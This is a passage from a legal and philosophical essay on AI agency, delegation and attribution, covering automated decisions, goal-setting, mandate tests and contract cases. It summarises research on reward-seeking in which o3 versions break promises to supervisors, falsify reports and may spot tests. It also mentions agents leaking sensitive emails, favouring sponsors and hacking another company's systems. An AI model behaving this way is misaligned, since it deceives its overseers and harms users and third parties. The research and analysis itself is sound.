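He lost by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, accepted that the natural reading of the letter favoured him. But they held that a decision to cancel interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached a conclusion about the payment date but not about the interest. He wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much. The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such situations were "unlikely to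 arise very often".

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation of a human mental process behind every decision was becoming "an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have examined whether the official's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the authority to cancel the interest and caused the letter to go out. Kerr saw no difference between this case and one in which an official dictates a letter, gets back a faulty version and signs it without checking. Nobody could safely rely on such letters if agencies could disown them by citing their officials' private thoughts.

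Kerr has the stronger argument about reliance. Pintarich could read the letter but had no way of knowing what Celantano was thinking, and his bank relied on the letter when it lent him money. The majority's prediction that this would rarely happen also looks doubtful, given how many official letters now come from templates and models.

Still, the statute gives the majority's view some support. It allowed officials to cancel interest only if they were satisfied of certain things, such as that cancelling it would be fair, and nobody had considered whether it would be. The majority noticed this point but did not need to rely on it. They also treated the need for a mental process as a general statement that might not apply to every issue, so the case does not establish that a computer can never make a decision under Australian law.

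Pintarich tried to add arguments from contract and estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on. The court refused because he had raised them too late. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court then declined to hear the case, so the majority's ruling stood.

Legislation can avoid the problem by treating a computer program's decision as the agency's own. Kerr cited an Australian statute on business names that does this. Under such a provision, it doesn't matter whether an official thought about the case.

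### The clerk who signs everything

Many of the refund agent's proposals would fall outside these data-protection rules, because a $20 refund is probably not a significant decision. But suppose the agent also recommends closing the accounts of customers it suspects of fraud, and it flags Ms Ortiz because of her nine broken kettles. The ICO's factors include effects on a person's finances and reputation, so a closure that marks her as a fraudster could well be significant. If a company can't reliably separate significant decisions from the others, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to all of them.

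The clerk gets 400 proposals in an eight-hour day, which allows 72 seconds for each. She has authority to reject any of them, but she signs them all without reading the records behind them.

| Test | What matters | Result for the clerk who signs everything |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidance and the UK's general test | Whether her review is more than a token | The agent decides |
| California | Whether she understands and analyses the output and can change the decision | The agent decides |
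| SCHUFA | How strongly others rely on the output | The proposal may itself be the decision |
| UK intelligence services | Whether she has an opportunity to step in | Not entirely automated |
| *Pintarich*, majority | Whether an official reached a conclusion | Possibly nobody decided |
| *Pintarich*, Kerr | Whether outsiders would take the result for a decision | The organisation decided |

The *Pintarich* rows would apply only if a public body ran the desk. Even then, the majority's answer is uncertain, because a clerk who presses "approve" may have reached only a very thin conclusion, to accept whatever the agent proposed. If the agent closed accounts without a clerk, no human would have reached a conclusion.

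Now suppose the company hires enough clerks for each to spend ten minutes on a case, trains them, and finds that they still agree with 99% of the agent's proposals. Under the UK and California tests the agent becomes an aid, because the clerks examine each case and can change the result. The answer is less clear under SCHUFA, where an outside vendor that supplies the proposals may still be making automated decisions if the company follows them in almost all cases. The agent's status can change under the UK and California tests without any change to its software, because those tests depend on how the reviewers work. The SCHUFA finding rested largely on what happened to the people with low scores.

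The tests also serve different purposes. Article 22 protects people from automated processing, so treating the system as the decision-maker gives them more rights. In *Pintarich* the question was whether an official had already used a legal power, so the absence of human thought let the agency start again. If the clerk closed Ms Ortiz's account without reading her file, that would help her challenge the closure under the GDPR, but if a tax official hadn't read a letter that cancelled her interest, she could still have to pay it.

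## Whether the system sets its own goals

A refund agent that closes customers' accounts without a clerk has taken over a decision, but it closes them to fight fraud, a goal the company chose. Many people would therefore call it a sophisticated tool, and a real agent only if it set its own goals.

### Means, sub-goals and final goals

People use "self-determination" for at least three abilities. Suppose the company has told the refund agent to resolve complaints fairly.

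- *Choosing means.* The agent pays Ms Ortiz by bank transfer because her card has expired. This is discretion over how to do the task.
- *Forming sub-goals.* The agent sets out to get a photograph of the kettle's switch. Nobody told it to collect photographs, and it has no use for this one except to settle her complaint.
- *Setting or revising final goals.* The agent stops trying to be fair and tries to get the highest customer ratings it can, whether or not the customers deserve their refunds.

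Only the last is self-determination in the strict sense. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, similarly distinguish an end goal from the plans and sub-goals that serve it. They think people still set most AI systems' end goals. A passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and the taxi works out the rest, including decisions that leave no time to consult anyone. But they don't think an agent's goals have to come from outside. People and other animals revise their end goals too, and a creature with fixed responses adapts badly when its circumstances change.

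An agent should drop a sub-goal when it stops being useful. If the manufacturer starts sending the company its own fault reports, the photographs no longer serve a purpose, and an agent that keeps demanding them has begun to treat getting them as an end in itself.

Vague instructions make it harder to judge whether a system has set its own goals. If a company tells an agent to treat customers "fairly", that could mean treating like cases alike or being more generous to customers who can't afford a new kettle. An agent that picks the second reading has interpreted the company's goal rather than replaced it, even if the managers dislike the result. It would be more worrying if the agent kept to that reading after the managers had explained what they meant.

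A system can also do harm without a final goal of its own. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model used harmful means that nobody had requested.

### Where an agent's goals come from

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) sorts everything into a hierarchy, written in Z, a set-theoretic notation for specifying programs.

- An *object* has a set of attributes and a set of actions it is capable of.
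- An *agent* is an object with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to bring about.
- An *autonomous agent* is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can generate goals.

In symbols,

agent = object + goals, where goals ≠ ∅

autonomous agent = agent + motivations, where motivations ≠ ∅.

On this account, even a coffee cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, because it serves that person's goal. It goes back to being an object when nobody is using it. Whether the cup counts as an agent can depend on the observer. A waiter who sees a half-full cup may take it for a customer's agent and leave it, or for an abandoned object and clear it away. Luck and d'Inverno claim only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it possesses one.

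They need autonomous agents to stop a regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never start, so some agents must generate their own, and motivations are what they generate them from. Greed is not a state of affairs, but it can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. Their main example is a factory robot with motivations of achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). Normally it generates goals about tyres. When its power runs low, it may switch to the goal of recharging, and when it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing. Luck and d'Inverno call this robot autonomous because nobody imposes these goals on it. (This has little to do with autonomy in the sense of working without human involvement. A supervisor could approve every tyre, and the robot would still qualify.)

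However, a designer installed the robot's motivations, deciding that achievement meant fitting tyres. The instruction "Resolve complaints fairly" works in much the same way. It has no end state for the refund agent to reach, but it gives rise to goals such as getting $30 to Ms Ortiz. If the robot is autonomous, the refund agent probably is too, although its managers wrote the instruction. Luck and d'Inverno could reply that motivations must be "non-derivative", meaning not taken from anything else. But then the robot would not be autonomous either, and perhaps people would not be, since nobody chooses to feel hungry.

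In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) require an agent to act on its "own agenda", but the agent need not have set that agenda itself. It may consist of evolved drives, as in animals, or of goals that someone else designed in, as in software. Even a thermostat meets their definition. A payroll program fails for reasons unrelated to its goals, because it runs once and then waits to be called again, and its output does not normally affect its later input.

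### Whether a system with given goals is only a tool

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that AI systems remain tools because people set their "intentions" from outside. For Rehak, agency also requires an internal representation of the situation, an alternative the agent could have taken, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. Rehak attributes variation in a chatbot's answers to random parameters built in by its developers, and notes that makers and operators adjust a system if it fails to serve its purpose. Rehak worries that calling such systems agents diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and use them. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly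 because these systems work within pre-programmed objectives.

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, supports the same conclusion with a thought experiment. A factory builds cars without human help once someone presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots don't stop. They make a substitute from other parts and produce a car that works but differs from the design. Calderonio concedes that the person who pressed the button may not be entirely responsible, since she could neither foresee nor control what happened. But he denies that the robots decided to adapt, because their program provided for adaptation from the beginning. A machine cannot object to its start signal, whereas a complex organism can choose whether to respond to a stimulus.

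The factory depends on a person to press the start button, but that doesn't mean she chose the substitute part. An employee who starts work when her manager asks also makes choices the manager never considered. A more important difference between the employee and the refund agent is that the employee has goals outside her job, so she can weigh the job against them and resign. The refund agent presumably has no other goals to weigh "resolve complaints fairly" against. This matters, but the agent can still make choices on the company's behalf that the company has not specified, which is all a delegated agent has to do.

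Rehak's worry about responsibility is reasonable, but we can take it seriously without calling the systems tools. Companies answer for many choices their employees make.

### Agency as a profile, a status or a legal device

Some philosophers prefer to profile systems on several dimensions rather than sort them into agents and non-agents. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, profiles each system by its goal-directedness, its autonomy and its abilities to affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. Chai and Railton use seven dimensions, including representing the environment, learning from results and acting without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef scores low, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room.

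Profiles are good for comparisons. They could show that an upgrade had made the refund agent much better at planning without changing what it can pay. But neither list has a dimension for acting on someone else's behalf, so a system working for the refund company and one working for nobody could have identical profiles.

*Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) draws on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, not a quantity inside a system, and that these attributions vary with the observer and the setting. In Samoan, for example, the grammar of a sentence can give clues about whom the speaker treats as an agent. The paper also cites a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI systems have "increasing agency". The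 paper adds that companies have a motive to say so anyway, because the public may then blame the software instead of its makers.

They are right about the motive, and people do confer the authority to pay refunds. But whether a clerk or the software chose the amount of a particular refund does not depend on who people say chose it.

Lawyers may be able to avoid the dispute. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that intent in law is a device for allocating responsibility and has never simply described what goes on in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court considered what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the other party, not what he privately intended. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. A court could therefore treat an AI system's conduct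 as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding that the system is conscious or making it a legal person.

Gervais and Nay also report experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal after repeated failures and came up with negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. These results concern means and sub-goals, so they do not suggest that the agents chose their own final goals. Evidence about means and sub-goals may be enough for a court, but a manager deciding how much authority to hand over needs to predict what the system will do next, and its actual aims matter a great deal for that prediction.

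### Ferreira's mandate test

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) classifies systems in two steps, based on who holds authority over them rather than where their goals came from.

To count as an agent at all, a system must have five things, at least in part: standing intentions, perception of its situation, some appraisal of what matters in that situation, a choice among permitted behaviours, and revision in response to feedback. The next step is to ask whether anyone holds a *mandate* over it. A mandate is a record, created when a principal authorises the system, of what it may do on the principal's behalf, and the principal must be able to revoke it. Ferreira calls an agent delegated if someone holds a mandate and "autonomous" if no one does. (This is yet another meaning of the word, and it is also unrelated to how often people step in.)

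| | Someone holds a revocable mandate | No one does |
|---|---|---|
| Has all five elements | Delegated agent, such as the refund agent | Autonomous agent, such as a program that learns a game by playing against itself |
| Lacks at least one | Delegated system, such as a thermostat or the refund script | Unmandated system, such as an old script still running after the company that set it up has gone |

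A thermostat's temperature setting is a minimal mandate, because the person who sets it gives the device a task and can change or cancel that task. But the thermostat lacks the organisation that would make it an agent. A self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even if the car needs no help on the road.

Ferreira also distinguishes holding the mandate from owning the system. The owner keeps the system running and can shut it down, while the principal authorises it to act. If a vendor runs the refund agent and the company holds the mandate, the vendor can stop the software, but the company decides whether the agent may pay anyone. If no one holds a mandate, the owner is responsible. Neither ownership nor the origin of the goals affects the classification. An agent whose maker gave it every goal would still be autonomous if the maker kept no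 authority over how it pursued them. A refund agent that invented a goal would remain delegated as long as the company's mandate was in force.

This test has the advantage that a company can apply it. Managers can look up the authorisation and try revoking it, whereas there is no agreed way to find out whether a goal is really a system's own. The test is weaker at the lower boundary, because a system needs the five elements only "in part" and it is hard to say how small a part is enough.

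Formally revoking a mandate does not stop the agent if its payment credentials still work. Ferreira treats revocation and shutdown as separate powers and requires every agent to have an identifiable owner who can effectively shut it down.

### Whether full self-determination would end delegation

Ferreira implies that handing a task to a fully self-determining system is not delegation at all, because "transfer without retained authority dissolves delegation". If so, tools, limited agents and fully self-determining systems do not form a single scale of increasingly complete delegation. Whether this is right depends on what full self-determination involves.

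A system that can set its own goals can still be a delegated agent. An estate agent can set her own goals, for example, but when she sells a house for a client, she adopts the client's goal for that job and keeps her own goals outside it.

Suppose instead that the refund agent starts to pursue high ratings while its mandate is still in force. It is then a delegated agent doing its job badly. Ferreira measures this as "agency loss":

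L = V(best authorised behaviour) − V(chosen behaviour),

where V is the value of a behaviour from the mandate's perspective. If a fair refund would be worth 20 to the company and the agent makes a generous one worth 12 to please the customer, the loss is 8. Behaviour outside the agent's authority counts as a violation, which Ferreira scores separately. A cashier who steals from the till is likewise still the shop's cashier until someone dismisses her.

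Suppose the company gives the agent a budget and tells it to pursue any goals it likes. The company can still take the budget back, so a mandate formally exists. But the company no longer wants anything in particular, so the agent cannot serve it well or badly, and V has nothing to measure. This looks more like a gift than a delegation. If the company had said "choose whatever projects would help our customers most", it would have set the final goal, and the agent would choose only sub-goals.

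So the consequence seems right, but only in the extreme case where the principal supplies no final goal. A principal can let an agent choose the means and many sub-goals, but an agent with no final goal from its principal is not acting on anyone's behalf. The more realistic danger is an agent that has its own aim while its mandate is in force. Such an agent might have a reason to avoid being stopped, and if it succeeded, the company would be left with only formal authority.

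### Aims that come from training

People may not set all of an AI system's goals, since training could give it one that nobody chose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for one such goal. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they and their users want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which the paper calls *reward-seeking*.

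A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models "believed" about the grader, in the sense of information that a model absorbs in training and acts on. They took two copies of a model and trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. The other copy got documents with the preferences swapped. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the models could not simply imitate one. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often they used a given style *f*:

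gap = R(grader prefers *f*, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer *f*),

where R is the share of answers that use *f*. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. (The main results use a logarithmic version.) The preferences had to conflict because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. The researchers also replaced users with OpenAI's leadership and with fictional EU regulations.

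They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from four stages of a single training run. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whichever party the grader was in conflict with. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts between two of the other parties.

The next test involved something more serious than coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

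| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents. The 9% is therefore the striking figure, because the model became much more honest once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Results were similar in a test that tempted models to falsify reports.

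To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but it often failed with the model trained to please users. The researchers also tried it on two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for one of these models, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2 for the original.

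This is fairly strong evidence that training changed whose preferences o3 followed. But it comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the versions without safety training may behave differently from the product OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers did not test every influence on the models, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behavior.

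The study does not show that o3 set its own goals. The method cannot show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so the approval may not be a final goal. If it is one, it came from outside the model, as Rehak and Formosa and colleagues would expect, but nobody set it, neither the developers nor the model. The results also count against Rehak's claim that these systems have no internal representation of their situation, because it is hard to see how a model could respond so differently to the two sets of documents without representing who wants what.

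This should concern the refund company, because if clerks score the agent's answers to last year's complaints, an agent that aims at fairness and one that aims at high scores from the clerks could do equally well. Their decisions would differ on complaints that no clerk checks or that clerks judge badly. The company could tell the agent that nobody will review a batch of cases, then see whether its decisions change, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a capable model may recognise this kind of check as a test.

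### Self-determination as a warning sign

An AI system does not have to set its own goals to be a delegated agent. If it did, nearly every AI system now in use would be a tool, including those that spend a company's money on terms nobody wrote down. Whether a system sets its own goals is also a separate criterion from how much discretion it has, because the former concerns whether the principal's goals still guide the choices left to the system.

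Discretion makes an unwanted aim harder to detect. The refund script has no room to pursue another aim, and any deviation would be obvious. A $30 payment from the refund agent might be an attempt to be fair or to get a good rating, and the managers may need to see hundreds of payments to tell which.

If a system shows signs of pursuing an aim its principal did not give it, the company should treat them as a warning about the mandate. It should narrow what the agent may do and make sure that the company can stop the payments. Such signs do not show that the agent has become an independent party. The company still holds the mandate, and an agent with unwanted aims gives it more reason to supervise.

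## How the law attributes an AI system's acts

Suppose the refund agent promises Ms Ortiz $300 for a $40 kettle, and the company replies that it never agreed to this. Whether she can hold the company to the promise depends on *attribution*, which means treating a system's act as the act of a person or company. Courts have long-standing rules for attributing what employees and other human agents do, and separate rules for what people do with machines. A delegated agent makes choices as an employee does but, like other machines, has no legal standing, so it isn't obvious which rules fit.

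### Programs as instruments of their users

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Kolt quotes, agency arises when one person (the principal) "manifests assent" to another person acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person agrees.

Control means a right to direct the work. Paying for the work or benefiting from it is not enough. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a company that sponsored a website with $8,000. When the site's operator published an allegedly defamatory message, the judges agreed that the company was not liable as his principal, because the contract gave it no say over what he published.

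The refund agent acts on the company's behalf and under its control, but it cannot give assent that the law would recognise. More basically, both parties must be persons, meaning individuals or bodies, such as corporations, that can hold legal rights and owe obligations, and a program is not a person in this sense. DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, compares a program to a calculator or a fax machine. The *Restatement*'s comment calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though only "at present".

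In one way, this rule is stricter on companies than the rule for employees. Under the section on employers reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment, but not for those an employee commits while off on a "frolic" of her own. DeMott denies that a malfunctioning program is comparable to an employee on a frolic, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction. A company therefore can't argue that its refund agent was no longer working for the company when it paid a fraudster.

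The rule is more lenient about accidents, however. An employer must pay for a clerk's carelessness on the job even if it trained and supervised her well. Someone who uses a machine is usually liable for an accident only if they were careless or a stricter rule applies, such as the rules on defective products. Software cannot be careless in the legal sense. If the company tested and monitored its agent properly, and the agent still reported Ms Ortiz to a fraud database by mistake, she might be unable to prove that anyone was negligent.

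### Contracts that nobody read

A contract normally requires two parties to agree, but under American legislation a company cannot escape a deal made by its software merely because nobody at the company agreed to it. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Automated transaction*, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human customer.

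The UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without an individual's review. Both the refund script and the refund agent qualify, but neither becomes a legal agent, because the Act's definition of a person leaves programs out and its official comment describes them as tools. Similarly, the federal law on electronic signatures protects a contract made through an electronic agent only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. These statutes establish that a contract needs no human thought at the moment it forms, a position the majority in *Pintarich* would not accept for an official's decision about tax. They leave open some questions about who is bound by the contract.

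The UETA's drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming. They accepted that programs might one day learn from experience and devise new instructions, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. The refund agent already fits that assumption poorly, since nobody preset the $300. But this seems irrelevant to Ms Ortiz, who is dealing with a company's refund desk and cannot know what its programmers fixed beforehand.

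What she could reasonably believe is more important. With human agents, courts use the doctrine of *apparent authority*, under which a principal is bound if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief can be traced to something the principal did. DeMott describes two cases that show how this works:

- In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company's agent hired singers to perform alongside its recordings, so that audiences could compare the two. The company had privately told him to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue. He hired the singers on the usual unconditional terms, and the court held the company to them, because the singers had no reason to suspect such an odd restriction.
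- In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man ordered old railway wagons using an email address at Recovery Express's domain, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court held that a company email address does not by itself show authority to buy railway wagons, or else the night watchman could bind the company to the same contracts as its president.

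A company that puts a refund agent on its help page does far more than give out an email address. If the agent's instructions allow only vouchers but it promises Ms Ortiz $40 in cash, she is in much the same position as the singers, since she can't read the instructions. A promise of $300 is different because most customers would suspect a mistake. By analogy with agency law, a court could hold the company to the $40 promise but not the $300 one, without deciding that the software is an agent.

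| What happens | If an employee did it | If the program is an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary refund | The company is bound | The company is bound |
| A refund that breaks a private limit | The company is bound if the customer reasonably believed in the authority | The company is probably bound, unless the customer knew of the mistake |
| Accidental harm to an outsider in the course of the work | The company is liable if the employee was careless | The company is liable if it was careless itself, or if a stricter rule applies |
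| Harm done while pursuing some unrelated aim | The company may escape liability | The company cannot plead a "frolic" |

Some businesses accept responsibility for their AI systems' errors without a court ordering them to. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. The chief executive honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

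### The airline that disowned its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page where the airline had written that it didn't give such refunds after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused his claim.

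In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

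The case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and the airline doesn't seem to have developed the argument the tribunal rejected. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about what kind of program the chatbot was, so the decision can't depend on how much the chatbot was left to work out for itself.

The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have a defence that Air Canada lacked. But the company's care makes no difference if the customer can show that the chatbot's statement became part of a contract. A company is probably more exposed to a contract claim when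 its refund agent says "we will pay you $40" than when its chatbot misdescribes a policy.

### What the programmer knew

The hardest cases depend on what a party knew when it made a contract. A seller who lists goods at a mistaken price can sometimes get out of the sale if the buyer knew about the mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* traces Singapore's rule to *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, in which six buyers ordered more than 1,600 laser printers that a website had listed at S$66 each instead of S$3,854. The court held the contracts void because the buyers knew the price was wrong.

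*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, concerned trades between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software written by a Mr Boonen. The software normally calculated its prices from the orders on the exchange. Boonen had also given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, for when there were too few orders. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side left the exchange with almost no orders. Quoine's software then began closing some customers' positions automatically, which meant buying ether for them at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program sold ether at about 10 bitcoin, some 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

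Quoine argued that its customers had made the trades by mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five judges looked to the programmer's knowledge. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, they reasoned that an algorithm works within parameters the programmer has set and will generally do only what it was programmed to do.

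According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test is whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a party acting under a mistake would accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. The trial judge had considered Boonen's state of mind only at the time he wrote the software. The appeal judges extended the period to the moment of the contract, so a programmer who discovers a problem before then can't rely on earlier ignorance.

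Boonen did not have the required knowledge. Asia Law Network adds that the mistake would not have qualified anyway, because it concerned how the platform worked rather than the terms of the trades. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), Quoine was liable for reversing the trades on its own initiative.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known the circumstances of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

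The majority's approach makes sense for a program like Boonen's, which is a tool in the same sense as the refund script. Boonen had in effect written the instruction "if there are no prices to go by, ask for 10", and the program later carried it out. It is reasonable to judge an instruction by what its writer knew.

### When nobody chose the price

Suppose the refund company also has a buying agent, with a budget and an instruction to keep the warehouse stocked. A supplier accidentally lists kettles at $0.40 instead of $40, and the agent orders 1,000 of them. The agent's developers never thought about kettles, and the company's managers are asleep when it places the order. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the uncertainty about whose mental state a court should examine when a company makes contracts through a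 non-deterministic AI system with no human involved at the time.

"Non-deterministic" is probably the wrong word for the difficulty, since a system can have discretion without randomness. A court could learn something by questioning Boonen because he chose the figure of 10 himself, but no person chose to buy kettles at $0.40.

If a court applied the *Quoine* test literally to the buying agent, the supplier would lose almost every time, because no programmer would have the required knowledge. The test would also give the company a reason not to monitor the agent's orders. If a manager watching them noticed the typing error before the contract formed, that knowledge might count as the company's.

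A court might instead treat the system's information as the company's. DeMott lists the imputation of an agent's knowledge to its principal among the ordinary effects of agency. If the buying agent's log records that the price is obviously a typing error and that it should order before the supplier notices, it seems fair to hold this against the company. But the result would then depend on what the software wrote down, and a company whose system logged less would keep the kettles it bought at the mistaken price.

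Mance's test seems better suited to this case because it doesn't depend on what anyone actually knew. A reasonable buyer would realise that a kettle doesn't cost 40 cents. The disadvantage is uncertainty, since traders need to know that their bargains will stand, and the majority's approach was presumably attractive partly because it is more certain. Few people would dispute that a price wrong by a factor of 100 or 250 is a mistake, but it is hard to tell whether a price 30% below the usual one is a mistake or a sale.

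### Whether agency law is a useful model

Legal scholars mostly agree that AI systems are not legal agents at present. They disagree about how much use agency law is anyway.

Kolt uses agency law to identify the problems AI agents raise. For example, a user might tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online. The user can't easily find out what the agent is doing (a problem of information). The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable or whether the agent may hand work to other agents (discretionary authority). The agent may also serve somebody else's interests (loyalty). Lawyers have dealt with these problems for centuries, but Kolt thinks their usual solutions may fail for AI. Monitoring is difficult when a system makes decisions that people can't interpret, at a speed and scale they can't match. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal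 infrastructure to make agents visible and to assign liability for them.

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should design against, rather than trying to deter software with the threat of lawsuits. To stop an agent from exceeding its authority, they rely partly on the interfaces through which programs send requests to other companies' computers, since a shop's system can refuse an order that the agent tries to place. They also find that computer scientists have largely overlooked the duty of loyalty. Developers train models to avoid harming people in general, but this may not stop a shopping agent from favouring a seller that has a deal with the agent's provider. Desai and Riedl want developers to train for loyalty too, and to have agents explain their plans so that users can correct them before the agents act.

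Agency law deals with pairs, one principal and one agent, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built a product around it and the user who gives it a task. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that control is spread too widely to tell who the principal is. They also argue that AI systems can't fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that the threat of liability can't deter breaches because the systems have no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

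Two studies cast doubt on the loyalty of AI agents. Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models and found that most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In work by Shapira and colleagues, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal details after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. A human agent who did this might have taken a bribe. The AI agents had nothing to gain, but they can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

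An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, considers who would fill the legal roles instead of the AI system. If a traveller books a flight through an airline's AI agent, the traveller is the third party, however helpful the software is. If a writer hires a literary agency that uses AI to pitch manuscripts, the agency is the legal agent and should take full responsibility for what its software does.

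These examples suggest that spread-out control is less of an obstacle than Cheong and colleagues think, at least for outsiders. Ms Ortiz doesn't need to know who trained the refund agent's model, because she can go to the company that put it on the help page. The company can then argue with its vendor. Human agency can also involve long chains of firms, employees and sub-agents, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that the law treats each link as a relationship between two parties. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* offers a reason for starting with the company: agency law lets people act through others and also ensures that they don't escape the consequences by doing so. That reason applies whether or not the "other" is a person.

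The objection is stronger when users are the ones harmed, because agency law then describes the wrong accurately but doesn't identify who committed it. Someone whose shopping agent favours a sponsor may have no contract with the company that trained the model and no way to show which company caused the bias. SCHUFA's borrowers had a similar problem even though only two companies were involved.

### Tools, employees and criminal intent

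The dispute became urgent in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no person had told them to. Anthropic soon disclosed similar incidents, and lawyers such as Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, began to ask whether a company could be liable for hacking done by its software.

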